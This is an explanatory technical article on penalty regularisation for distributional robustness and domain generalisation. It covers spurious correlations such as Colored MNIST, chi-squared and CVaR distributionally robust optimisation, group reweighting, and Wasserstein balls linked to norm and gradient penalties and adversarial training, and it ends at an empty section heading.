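# Penalty regularisation for distributional robustness and domain generalisation

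## Why low average training loss does not ensure good performance elsewhere

Penalty regularisation for distributional robustness is a group of machine-learning methods for training models that still work when the data change. Each method adds to the training loss a penalty that grows as the model departs from a desired property, such as having the same error rate in every hospital that supplied training data. The methods draw on two lines of research. Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model to perform well on the worst distribution in a chosen set. Domain generalisation uses data from several sources to train a model that predicts well on a new one. Both address a weakness of ordinary training, which is that low average loss on the training data does not ensure good performance on other data.

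A predictor f maps an input X, such as a photograph, to a guess at a label Y, such as the animal in it. A loss function ℓ gives each guess a number that is larger for worse errors, and the risk of f is its expected loss on a given data distribution. Because that distribution is not fully known, standard training minimises the average loss over all the available examples, which is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). If training and test examples come from the same distribution, and nothing else is known about it, no algorithm does better than ERM in the long run. Arjovsky (2021) restates this classical result in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* and then asks what happens when the condition fails.

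It often fails because data have sources. Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Generalization*, define a domain as a joint distribution over inputs and labels; in practice it is one hospital, one camera or one period, and many papers say "environment" instead. The risk in domain e is

R_e(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) from domain e.

ERM pools the examples from all training domains and ignores which domain each came from. Covariate shift occurs when the distribution of inputs, P(X), differs between domains while the relation of label to input, P(Y|X), stays fixed. Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X) itself. The two can occur together, and *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) treats this combination as the case to plan for.

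Domain generalisation is the task of learning from several training domains to perform well in a new one from which no data are available, labelled or unlabelled. Domain adaptation is easier in that the learner also has some data from the target domain, typically without labels. For example, preparing a model for a new hospital is domain adaptation if the hospital sends a batch of undiagnosed scans before the model goes into use, and domain generalisation if it sends no data.

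The standard example is a classifier that identifies cows by their background. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, showed that a commercial image tagger recognised a cow on an Alpine pasture with 99% confidence but did not include "cow" among its top five labels for a cow on a beach. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned this into a thought experiment about classifying cows and camels. Most pictures of cows show green pasture and most pictures of camels show desert, so a network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. The background is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in training but its relation to the label changes elsewhere.

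Beery and colleagues also measured the effect of new surroundings, using images from automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. Their classifier misclassified 19.06% of images from its training locations and 41.04% from new locations, although the species were the same and their overall proportions similar. Cropping each image to the animal reduced both error rates by about half, to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error at new locations was still more than double that at the training locations, so background cannot be the whole explanation.

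The question still matters for larger models. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) presents a benchmark of spurious correlations for large vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) starts from the concern that such models may keep using background shortcuts when the object is absent or ambiguous.

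In the cow example, the shift is a covariate shift, because a cow on a beach is still a cow and P(Y|X) never changes. Shape predicts the label perfectly and background only 80% or 90% of the time, so, as Arjovsky points out, ERM with unlimited data would learn to use shape. Real networks train on limited data and still rely on the background. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied why, using deliberately easy tasks in which a linear rule on the stable features classifies every example correctly and the spurious feature takes only two values. In one task, built from handwritten digits, they strengthened the correlation between the spurious feature and the label in training, and accuracy on test data with the correlation reversed fell steadily. They trace the failure to two imbalances that the correlation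 creates in a finite training set. One affects where a maximum-margin classifier places its boundary, and the other affects which classifier gradient descent reaches in finite time. They show that in easy tasks with neither imbalance, these classifiers ignore the spurious feature. Concept shift is harder, because more data from the same training domains need not help at all.

### Why every method needs an assumption

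Learning from a finite sample has limits even without a distribution shift. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives a no-free-lunch theorem for any algorithm that sees at most m labelled examples from a set of 2m possible inputs. For every such algorithm, there is a labelling rule and a distribution for which a perfect predictor exists, but the algorithm's output has an error of at least 1/10 with probability at least 1/10. The proof averages over all possible labelling rules. A fresh input lies outside the sample at least half of the time, and any guess on such an input is wrong half of the time when averaged over the rules. The average error is therefore at least 1/4, so at least one rule must give an average error that high.

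Restricting the rules a learner can choose from, the usual way to make low training loss carry over to new inputs, is not enough when training and test inputs come from different regions. In *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the learner every label in the training region, without noise, and ask it to recover the rule on an infinite set of inputs. They prove that for any class of more than two yes-or-no rules, no fixed amount of training is enough for every way of dividing the inputs into seen and unseen.

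Low training loss does not ensure good performance elsewhere because different rules can agree on every training input. Given three different rules that each assign one of two labels to every input, at least two rules must agree on any given input. There are infinitely many inputs but only three pairs of rules, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. If the training region consists only of those inputs, no learner can tell the two rules apart, however many examples it sees, yet the rules differ somewhere outside that region.

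A guarantee therefore has to rest on an assumption that connects the training domains to the test domains, and how strong that assumption must be depends on the setting. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) cites a proof by Ahuja and colleagues that, even in a simple linear setting, generalisation is impossible unless the values of the causal features in training and test overlap. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), a large comparison of methods, notes that each algorithm assumes a different kind of invariance across domains and that nobody can test the assumption in advance.

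If training and test domains are random draws from one population of domains, and the goal is a low average risk over that population, ERM is still the best choice without further knowledge. Nagarajan and colleagues object that common benchmarks have only three or four training domains, too few to represent any population. This is one reason researchers mostly aim for a low worst-case risk instead.

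### Worst case, constraint and penalty

A demand for robustness can take three mathematical forms. The worst-case form names a set U of distributions, the ambiguity set, and minimises the largest risk in it:

minimise over f: max over e in U of R_e(f).

The choice of U encodes all assumptions about the test domain. U must be large enough to contain the real test domain, but small enough that some predictor can still do well in the worst case.

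The constraint form describes the predictor instead of the test distributions. Write R(f) for the average training risk and D(f) for some measure of how differently f behaves across domains, for example the gap between its risks in two hospitals. Then

minimise R(f) subject to D(f) ≤ ε.

In the penalty form, D moves into the objective with a weight λ ≥ 0:

minimise R(f) + λ D(f).

A Lagrange multiplier links the constrained and penalty forms. The Lagrangian is L(f, λ) = R(f) + λ (D(f) − ε), and the learner chooses f to minimise its maximum over λ ≥ 0. If D(f) > ε, L grows without bound as λ increases, so the learner must satisfy the constraint. If λ is fixed instead, −λε is a constant, and minimising L over f is the same as minimising the penalty form R(f) + λ D(f). If R and D are convex and a multiplier exists at the constrained solution, that solution also minimises the penalty form with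 λ set to the multiplier, as Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) recall in *Position*.

Neural network training is not a convex problem, so the penalised and constrained forms may not have the same solution. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x on the interval from 0 to π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, with ε between 0 and 1. Cosine falls as x grows, so the solution is the largest permitted x, which is arcsin ε. The penalty form minimises cos x + λ sin x, which is concave on this interval, so its minimum is always at an endpoint. If λ < 1, the minimum is at π/2, which violates the constraint. If λ > 1, it is at 0, which satisfies the constraint with unnecessary slack. No λ gives arcsin ε, not even the correct multiplier, ε/√(1 − ε²).

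This criticism applies only in part to domain generalisation. Many of its penalties measure a gap that cannot be negative, and the goal is to make that gap zero. Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical methods that penalise constraint violations, which include penalties of this kind. But if the gap D is smooth, its slope is zero wherever D is zero, so a finite λ generally leaves some gap, and the penalised solution approaches the constrained one only as λ grows without limit.

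The penalty weight λ sets how much of an increase in average risk is accepted for a given reduction in the gap, but one cannot tell from λ in advance how large a gap will remain. The same problem arises when penalties are used to make networks sparse, and in one example the search for a suitable weight took seven full training runs. Choosing λ is harder in domain generalisation because there are no data from the test domain on which to compare values.

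### Colored MNIST

Two small examples from Arjovsky and colleagues serve as test cases for the methods that follow. Colored MNIST is built from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, then flip it with probability 0.25 to produce the final label. A classifier that uses only shape therefore has an expected accuracy of at most 75%. They then colour each image red, which stands for label 1, or green, which stands for label 0. The colour agrees with the final label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test domain.

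This is a concept shift because the most likely label for the same image changes between the training and test domains. For example, the shape of a red 7 favours label 1 by three to one. In the first training domain, the colour red favours label 1 by a further four to one, so the probability of label 1 is 12/13, or about 92%; in the second it is about 96%. In the test domain, red favours the other label by nine to one, and the probability of label 1 drops to 25%.

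With equal amounts of data from the two training domains, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time. It is also the better guide whenever colour and shape disagree, so the most accurate classifier on the pooled distribution follows colour on every image. A network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained with ERM reached 87.4% accuracy on the training domains and 17.1% on the test domain. The excess over 85% probably reflects memorised label noise. The same kind of network trained on greyscale versions of the images scored 73.5% on the training domains and 73.0% on the test domain. Better optimisation or more images from the two training domains would not have fixed ERM's poor test performance, because ERM minimises average training loss and following colour achieves that.

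### The linear example

The second case replaces images with two numbers, which makes exact calculation possible. In a domain with parameter s,

X1 is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance s. Y is X1 plus Gaussian noise of variance s, and X2 is Y plus Gaussian noise of variance 1.

The training domains have s = 10 and s = 20. X1 is a cause of Y, and X2 is an effect of Y. The task is to choose a₁ and a₂ so that a₁X1 + a₂X2 predicts Y with the smallest mean squared error.

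Both inputs act as noisy readings of Y. X1 misses Y by noise of variance s, and X2 misses it by noise of variance 1. The best combination weights each reading by the inverse of its noise variance, which gives

a₁ = 1/(s + 1), a₂ = s/(s + 1).

The weights on X1 and X2 are 1/11 and 10/11 for s = 10, and 1/21 and 20/21 for s = 20. Least squares depends on the data only through average squares and products, which are linear in s in this example. Pooling equal amounts of data from the two domains therefore gives the same weights as a single domain with s = 15, which are 1/16 and 15/16. Pooled least squares puts most of the weight on X2 because X2 is by far the more precise reading in both training domains.

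The table compares that predictor with the rule "predict X1". The last three columns are possible test domains, and in two of them the equation for X2 does not hold.

| Mean squared error | s = 10 (training) | s = 20 (training) | s = 0.1 | s = 10, X2 held at 0 | s = 10, X2 = −Y + noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled least squares | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 18.8 | 73.6 |
| Predict X1 | 10 | 20 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |

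The pooled predictor has one sixteenth of the other predictor's average risk on the training domains, but a higher risk in all three test domains. This includes the domain with s = 0.1, where all three equations keep their form and only the variance is smaller. Setting X2 to one million shifts the pooled prediction by 937,500, so if test domains may set X2 to any value, every linear rule that gives X2 nonzero weight has unbounded worst-case risk. If they may also set X1 to any value, while Y remains X1 plus noise of bounded variance, "predict X1" is the only linear rule with finite worst-case risk.

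One clue in the training data is that regressing Y on X1 alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both domains, while regressing Y on both inputs gives weights that differ between domains. The risk of the rule "predict X1" and the variance of X1 are less helpful because both double from one training domain to the other.

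## Worst-case risk over reweighted data, and why it acts as a variance penalty

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a model to minimise its worst-case expected loss over a set of distributions, called the ambiguity set. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace the idea to two older ways of planning under uncertainty. Stochastic programming, which dates from 1955, minimises expected cost under a single distribution that is assumed to be known. Robust optimisation, which Soyster proposed in 1973, uses no probabilities and guards against the worst values the unknown quantities can take within a set, so its decisions can be very cautious. DRO keeps the probabilities but treats the distribution as uncertain. Herbert Scarf had already done this in 1958 for a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand.

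An ambiguity set based on a known mean and variance is broader than necessary when data are plentiful, because very different distributions can share both. More recent work therefore uses all distributions within a set distance, or radius, of a reference distribution. The reference is usually the empirical distribution, which gives each of the n training examples a weight of 1/n. The radius determines how much change the learner guards against, and at radius zero DRO is the same as ERM.

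### The chi-squared ball

One family of distances compares the weights that two distributions give to the same examples. For distributions P and Q with probabilities p_i and q_i, the φ-divergence is

D_φ(P‖Q) = Σ q_i φ(p_i/q_i),

where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. Choosing φ(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, choose φ(t) = ½(t − 1)², which gives the chi-squared divergence, and take the ball of radius ρ/n around the empirical distribution as their ambiguity set. The ball contains all weights p_1, …, p_n that are non-negative, sum to 1 and satisfy

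½ Σ (n p_i − 1)² ≤ ρ.

Every distribution in this ball is a reweighting of the training examples. It can give rare or difficult examples more weight, but it cannot include inputs that are missing from the sample. Wasserstein sets, which are defined by how far examples move, can include such inputs.

### Deriving the penalty

Let z_1, …, z_n be the losses of a fixed predictor on the training examples, with mean z̄ and variance s² = (1/n) Σ (z_i − z̄)². The worst-case risk is the largest value of Σ p_i z_i over the ball. Duchi and Namkoong start by centring the weights, writing u_i = p_i − 1/n. Since the u_i sum to zero,

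Σ p_i z_i = z̄ + Σ u_i (z_i − z̄),

and the constraint becomes Σ u_i² ≤ 2ρ/n². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

Σ u_i (z_i − z̄) ≤ (√(2ρ)/n) · √(n s²) = √(2ρ s²/n).

The two sides are equal when each u_i is proportional to z_i − z̄ and the constraint holds with equality. The worst-case weights are then

p_i = 1/n + √(2ρ) (z_i − z̄) / (n √(n s²)).

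It remains to check that no weight is negative. The example with the lowest loss has the smallest weight, so it is the only one that needs checking. If its weight is at least zero,

worst-case risk = z̄ + √(2ρ s²/n).

Minimising the worst case over the ball is then the same as minimising the average loss plus a penalty proportional to the standard deviation of the losses, although this penalty is usually called variance regularisation.

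For example, suppose four training examples have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. The mean is 0.30 and the variance is 0.035. With ρ = 0.5, the penalty is √(0.25 × 0.035), or about 0.094. The table gives the worst-case weights for this and other values of ρ.

| ρ | Weight on 0.1 | Weight on 0.2 | Weight on 0.3 | Weight on 0.6 | Worst-case risk | Mean plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
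| 0.5 | 0.116 | 0.183 | 0.250 | 0.450 | 0.394 | 0.394 |
| 1.75 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.625 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.028 | 0.211 | 0.761 | 0.526 | 0.529 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.624 |

The formula is exact up to ρ = 1.75, where the weight on the smallest loss reaches zero. Beyond that point the formula would need a negative weight, so it overstates the worst case. At ρ = 6 it gives 0.624, more than the largest loss. Duchi and Namkoong show that if all losses lie in an interval of length M, the formula exceeds the true worst case by at most 2Mρ/n. For fixed ρ, this error bound shrinks like 1/n, while the penalty shrinks only like 1/√n. They also show that, for a fixed predictor whose loss varies, the probability that the formula is exact approaches 1 as n grows.

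### Why the worst case is easier to minimise

If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, so is its weighted average for any fixed weights. The worst-case risk is the maximum of these averages, so it is convex too. The standard deviation of the loss may not be convex. Duchi and Namkoong give the example of guessing X with a number θ, where the loss is |θ − X| and X is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. When θ is above 2 or below −2, moving it further away adds the same amount to every loss, so the standard deviation stays at √2. At θ = 0 it is about 0.75. A convex function that is constant far out in both directions must be constant everywhere, so the standard deviation is not convex in θ.

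Kuhn and colleagues note that mean-variance problems can be computationally intractable even when the loss is convex. The worst-case risk is a tractable substitute, and it is convex whenever the loss is. The two objectives agree wherever the weight check passes, so the penalised objective is also convex on any convex region where the check passes at every point. This advantage does not apply to neural networks, because their loss is not convex in their parameters.

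### Other divergences and the choice of radius

Other smooth divergences give the same penalty when the radius is small. Kuhn and colleagues prove this for bounded losses and any φ that is twice continuously differentiable near 1, with φ(1) = φ′(1) = 0 and φ″(1) = 2. The worst case over the ball of radius r is

mean loss + √(r · variance) + a remainder that vanishes faster than √r.

This holds because every such φ is close to (t − 1)² near t = 1, and in a small ball all the probability ratios that matter are near 1. The condition φ″(1) = 2 only fixes the scale. Duchi and Namkoong's φ is half as large, so their radius ρ/n corresponds to r = 2ρ/n.

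Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, use this expansion to choose the radius. Under their conditions and for large n, the smallest achievable worst-case risk is an upper confidence bound on the smallest achievable true risk. At 95% confidence, the penalty is 1.645 standard deviations divided by √n, as in the textbook one-sided bound for a mean.

A radius of this kind shrinks as data accumulate. It protects against sampling error, assuming the test data come from the same distribution as the sample. Protecting against a real change in distribution requires a radius that stays fixed as n grows.

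### Gains on rare classes

Penalising variance can help even without a distribution shift. Standard bounds on a predictor's true risk contain its average training loss plus a term proportional to √(variance/n), and ERM minimises only the first. Duchi and Namkoong show that this matters in an example they describe as specially constructed. X is 0 with probability 1/√n and otherwise 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the task is to estimate the median, which is 0. A slight surplus of 1s or −1s in the sample moves the ERM estimate to 1 or −1, where the excess risk is 1/√n. For n ≥ 20, this happens with probability at least 8.8%. Duchi and Namkoong measure the loss of each estimate relative to the loss of estimating 0, so estimating 0 has no variance. The robust estimator's excess risk is at most 45 log n / n with probability at least 1 − 4/n.

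Duchi and Namkoong's experiments on real data concern classes with few examples. In one, a linear classifier predicts whether an HIV-1 enzyme will cut a given protein fragment. Of the 6,590 fragments, 1,360 are in the positive class. They trained with the logistic loss on a random nine tenths of the data, tested on the rest and repeated this 50 times. ERM misclassified 18.79% of the positive class and 3.17% of the negative class. With ρ = 10,000, the robust classifier misclassified 14.65% and 3.32%, and overall error fell from 6.39% to 5.67%.

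The other experiment used 804,414 Reuters news articles in four overlapping categories. The smallest, Economics, contained about 15% of the articles. On the test data, recall for Economics was 67.6% with ERM and 76.8% with the robust classifier at ρ = 100,000, while precision fell from 89.0% to 86.6%. Raising ρ to a million increased recall to 79.7% but reduced precision to 74.8%.

ERM can leave losses high on a small class if doing so slightly lowers them on a large one. Those high losses add to the variance, so the robust objective gives them more weight. The resulting gain on the rare class would matter if that class became more common. The error rates in the HIV experiment imply that, if both classes were equally common and nothing else changed, the overall error would be 11.0% for ERM and 9.0% for the robust classifier.

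Duchi and Namkoong did not test on shifted data, however, and their largest gains came at radii for which their theory is uninformative. With ρ = 10,000 and about 5,900 training examples, their lower bound on the penalty is zero. In the HIV experiment, the average logistic loss on test data rose from 0.171 to 0.303 while the number of mistakes fell, which they say they cannot explain.

### Conditional value at risk

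Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, corresponds to a different ambiguity set. At level α it is the average of the worst fraction α of the losses. The same number is the worst case over all weights that sum to 1 and lie between 0 and 1/(αn). For the four losses above and α = ½, the cap is ½. The worst case therefore puts half the weight on 0.6 and half on 0.3, and CVaR is 0.45. It can also be written as a minimum,

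CVaR = min over η: η + (1/α) · average of max(z_i − η, 0),

so a learner can minimise over η and the model's parameters together. The sum is convex if the loss is.

CVaR is useful when the training data contain unlabelled subgroups. If a subgroup makes up at least a share α of the training distribution, its own distribution gives no example more than 1/α times its original weight. That distribution therefore lies in CVaR's uncertainty set, and the risk on the subgroup cannot exceed CVaR. The set is a φ-divergence ball in which φ is zero up to t = 1/α and infinite beyond. Because this φ is flat around 1, the variance expansion does not apply, and CVaR penalises only the upper tail of the losses.

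### When reweighting returns the ordinary classifier

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, study φ-divergence balls of fixed radius, which are intended for real distribution shifts. They conclude that in classification, minimising the worst-case risk over such a ball tends to give the classifier that is best for the training distribution.

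Their argument depends on how people judge classifiers. The usual measure is the error rate, which is the average of a loss that is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. With only two possible losses, all a reweighting can do to raise the risk is move weight from correct examples to mistakes. For a classifier with training error p and a chi-squared ball of radius δ, the derivation above gives a worst-case error of

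p + √(2δ p(1 − p)),

or 1 if the ball is large enough to put all the weight on mistakes. Nothing about the classifier matters except p, and a larger p never gives a smaller worst case. Hu and colleagues prove this for φ-divergences in general: as long as the worst-case error is below 1, it ranks classifiers in the same order as the ordinary error.

Colored MNIST shows how this can go wrong. Colour agrees with the label on 85% of the pooled training images but only 10% of the test images, which places the test distribution within a radius of 2.21 of the training distribution. At that radius, a classifier that predicts from colour has a worst-case error of about 90%. A classifier that predicts from shape has a worst-case error of 100%, because the distributions within that radius include one consisting only of images for which shape predicts the wrong label. DRO therefore selects the colour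 classifier, although the shape classifier is far more accurate in the test domain.

In practice, learners train with a smooth substitute for the error rate, such as the logistic loss. Hu and colleagues show that the problem remains with such substitutes if the data are unlimited and the model can represent any function. For common substitutes, the robust solution then predicts the same labels as the most accurate classifier for the training distribution, wherever the worst-case distribution has any weight. They prove a weaker result for finite data and restricted models with a single real-valued output, including neural networks. Any solution where robust training can settle is also one where ERM can settle if it uses a steeper loss, meaning one that reacts more strongly to examples with high losses. Robust training then amounts to ERM with a different loss, which may be why logistic loss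 rose in the HIV experiment while errors fell.

The argument has limits. A steeper loss can lead a restricted model to a different classifier, as it did in Duchi and Namkoong's experiments. The argument also does not affect their guarantees, because these use a shrinking radius and cover only sampling error. In regression, the training loss can be the same as the test loss, so Hu and colleagues accept that reweighting may give real robustness.

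DRO does not help in the linear example. Within one training domain, the error of every linear rule is Gaussian with mean zero, so the squared losses of any two rules have the same distribution up to a scale factor. The worst case therefore multiplies every rule's average loss by the same constant, so least squares remains the best rule. On the pooled data, the losses of "predict X1" are more than ten times those of pooled least squares at every quantile, so DRO ranks "predict X1" below pooled least squares at every radius. The ball also never contains the test domain where X2 is held at 0, because X2 equals 0 with probability zero in training.

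A steeper loss also makes training more sensitive to outliers. If the example with loss 0.6 in the table were mislabelled, robust training with ρ = 0.5 would still raise its weight from 0.25 to 0.45. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) applied DRO to large real tasks where the test data come from a subpopulation of the training data. They found relatively poor performance and severe instability, and identified outliers as one direct cause.

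### Restricting the reweighting

Hu and colleagues respond by restricting the ambiguity set. Their user first sorts the training examples into categories, for example by class, place or time of collection. The assumption is that only the proportions of the categories will change, while the distribution within each category stays the same. All examples in a category then share one weight. If category z has share π_z and risk R_z, and R is the overall risk, the worst case over a chi-squared ball of moderate radius δ is

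R + √(2δ Σ π_z (R_z − R)²).

The penalty now depends on how much the risk differs between categories, not between examples within a category. If the categories are the training domains, it penalises the spread of risk across domains. Group DRO uses the same kind of set but allows every mixture of the categories.

This changes the result on Colored MNIST if the categories separate images whose colour matches the label from those whose colour does not. The shape classifier has a risk of 25% in both categories, so its penalty is zero. The colour classifier has a risk of 0% in the first and 100% in the second, and a radius of 0.04 is enough to raise its worst-case risk above 25%.

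Hu and colleagues compared ERM, unrestricted DRO and their restricted version on eight datasets, using linear models and a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius 0.5. They tested robustness to changes in class proportions on all eight, and to changes in the proportions of subcategories within classes on four. They measured the worst-case error over these changes on held-out data. The restricted version had a lower worst-case error than ERM in 11 of the 12 comparisons, while unrestricted DRO did in only two. On the Adult dataset, for example, both ERM and unrestricted DRO had a worst-case error of 30.4%, against 19.1% for the restricted version. However, the restricted version raised ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7% on Adult, and raised it in 11 of the 12 comparisons overall.

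The restricted version has an advantage on this test, which measures robustness to exactly the changes it is trained to handle. A user who chooses the wrong categories does not get this robustness. If the Colored MNIST images were grouped by digit, for example, the colour classifier would have a risk of about 15% in every category and therefore almost no penalty.

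## Worst-case risk over moved inputs: gradient penalties and adversarial training

A Wasserstein ball, unlike a chi-squared ball, can include inputs that are missing from the sample, such as a scan from a new machine. This is because Wasserstein distances measure how far data points have to move to turn one distribution into another. A transport plan from P to Q is a joint distribution of pairs (z, z′) in which z follows P and z′ follows Q. It specifies how much probability mass travels from each point to each other point. If d(z, z′) is the distance between two points, the Wasserstein distance of order p is

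W_p(P, Q) = (min over plans: E[d(z, z′)^p])^(1/p).

W₁ is therefore the smallest possible average move, and W₂ the smallest possible root-mean-square move. W_∞, the limiting case, is the smallest possible value of the longest move. In classification, researchers usually set the distance between points with different labels to infinity, so that only the inputs can move.

In the linear example, a large enough Wasserstein ball around the training data contains even the test domain with X2 held at 0. In the training domain with s = 10, X2 has mean 0 and variance 21, and all its values have to move to 0, so the W₂ distance between the two domains is √21, or about 4.6.

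### The dual form and adversarial training

A Wasserstein ball contains infinitely many distributions, but the worst case over it has a simpler dual form. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, state it for a ball of radius ε around n training points z_1, …, z_n. For a loss h(z) and finite p,

worst-case risk = min over γ ≥ 0: γε^p + average over i of max over z: [h(z) − γ d(z, z_i)^p].

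Here γ sets how heavily moving a data point is penalised. The adversary, an imagined opponent who chooses the data, moves each training point to wherever the loss minus γ times the transport cost is largest.

It is easy to check that every γ gives an upper bound on the worst case. If Q is in the ball, some plan moves the training distribution to Q at an average cost of at most ε^p. Subtracting γ times this cost from the expected loss under Q leaves at most the average of the maxima, and adding it back contributes at most γε^p. The rest of the theorem is that the lowest of these bounds is exact. If the loss grows faster than distance to the power p, the worst case is infinite, as it is for squared loss over a W₁ ball.

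For W_∞ the dual needs no price:

worst-case risk = average over i of max over z with d(z, z_i) ≤ ε: h(z).

Every training point may move by up to ε, independently of the others. Choosing model parameters θ to minimise this quantity is adversarial training, the usual defence against small, deliberate alterations that make a model misclassify its input:

minimise over θ: average over i of max over x with ‖x − x_i‖ ≤ ε: ℓ(θ; x, y_i).

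Training alternates between the two problems, searching for a change to each example that raises the loss, then updating θ to lower the loss on the changed examples. The fast-gradient method replaces the loss by its linear approximation at x_i and takes one step to the edge of the ball. Under the maximum norm, which measures the largest change in any coordinate, that step adds or subtracts ε in every coordinate according to the sign of the gradient. The projected-gradient method takes several smaller steps and moves the input back to the nearest point in the ball whenever it leaves.

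Neither method is sure to find the worst alteration. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) prove in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* that finding it is NP-hard for networks with ReLU units, which output max(0, t). So in practice, adversarial training minimises an estimate of the worst case that may be too low.

### Linear predictors and the norm penalty

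For linear predictors, the worst case over a W₁ ball is exactly a familiar penalty. Let w be the weights of a linear classifier, y the label (1 or −1) and ℓ(y w·x) the loss. Suppose ℓ is L-Lipschitz, which means that its slope never exceeds L in size. Gao and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions,

worst-case risk = mean loss + ε · L · ‖w‖_*.

The dual norm ‖w‖_* is the largest value of w·v over all v of norm at most 1. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, and the dual of the maximum norm is the sum of absolute values.

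The published version, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, 2022), gives conditions that the hinge and logistic losses satisfy. Inputs may lie anywhere in the space, and labels stay fixed. The loss need not be convex, but the ratio ℓ(t)/|t| must come arbitrarily close to L at values of t arbitrarily far from zero.

The proof uses the dual variable γ, the penalty per unit of distance moved. Moving an input by distance D changes the score w·x by at most ‖w‖_* D, and so changes the loss by at most L‖w‖_* D. At γ = L‖w‖_*, no move raises the loss by more than the penalty γD, and the dual bound equals the formula above. At any smaller γ, the adversary can increase the loss minus the penalty without limit by moving a point far enough, so the bound is infinite. The best γ is therefore L‖w‖_*.

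Norm penalties are much older than Wasserstein DRO, and this result shows what their weight means. With λ = εL, the penalty protects against an average move of ε. The W₁ ball therefore adds little for linear classifiers, since training one with a suitable norm penalty already gives this protection. *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (2024) extends such equivalences to wider classes of losses and transport costs. *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) gives necessary conditions for these equivalences and shows that for balls of higher order the equivalent penalty generally must take another form.

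### A worked case with the hinge loss

The hinge loss max(0, 1 − y w·x), where y w·x is the margin, has L = 1. For w = (2, −1) and a single training point x = (1, 0.5) with label 1, the margin is 1.5 and the loss is 0. The radius is 0.1 in the maximum norm, whose dual norm gives ‖w‖_* = 2 + 1 = 3.

The W_∞ adversary can move the whole point by at most 0.1 in each coordinate. The most harmful move takes it to (0.9, 0.6), which reduces the margin from 1.5 to 1.2. This is still above 1, so the loss stays at 0.

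The W₁ constraint limits only the average distance moved, so the adversary can leave most of the mass in place and move a small share m by 0.1/m. The margin of that share falls by 0.3/m, and the expected loss is max(0, 0.3 − 0.5m).

| Share of mass moved | Distance moved | Margin after the move | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.25 |
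| 0.01 | 10 | −28.5 | 0.295 |

As m shrinks, the loss approaches the penalty ε · L · ‖w‖_* = 0.1 × 1 × 3 = 0.3, but no distribution in the ball reaches this value exactly. If inputs are bounded, as pixel values are, the adversary cannot get close to it. For example, if no input could move further than 1, the worst case would be 0.25, and the norm penalty would be only an upper bound.

A W₂ ball of the same radius gives an intermediate result. The adversary's best option is to move 9% of the mass a distance of one third, for an expected loss of 0.045. Long moves count for more under W₂ because it squares the distance.

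### Smooth losses and the gradient penalty

For nonlinear models, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input takes the place of the weights. Let g_i be the dual norm of this gradient at training point z_i. Moving z_i a short distance t_i raises its loss by about g_i t_i at most. Subject to the average of t_i^p being at most ε^p, the largest possible average of g_i t_i is, by Hölder's inequality, ε times (average of g_i^q)^(1/q), where q = p/(p − 1). Gao and colleagues prove that for p > 1

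worst-case risk = mean loss + ε · (average of g_i^q)^(1/q) + a remainder.

The gradient must change at most in proportion to the distance moved, with some extra growth allowed for long moves. The remainder is then of order ε² for p ≥ 2 and ε^p for p between 1 and 2. For finite p, the result also requires the radius to shrink like 1/√n.

For W_∞, every point moves by ε, and the penalty is ε times the average gradient norm. Adversarial training with a small radius is therefore close to ERM with this penalty. For W₂, the penalty is ε times the root-mean-square gradient norm, because the adversary moves points further where the loss is steeper. Suppose two training points have gradient norms of 1 and 3, and ε = 0.1. The W_∞ penalty is 0.2. The W₂ penalty is about 0.224, and the points move by about 0.045 and 0.134, respectively.

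The case p = 1 is different because the adversary may move points arbitrarily far, and the gradient at a training point does not reliably predict the loss far away. Gao and colleagues give an example on the interval from 0 to 1 in which the worst case falls short of the first-order penalty by order ε^1.5, not ε². In general, they show only that the W₁ worst case lies between a fraction of the penalty and the full penalty, up to small corrections.

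### A price on transport instead of a fixed radius

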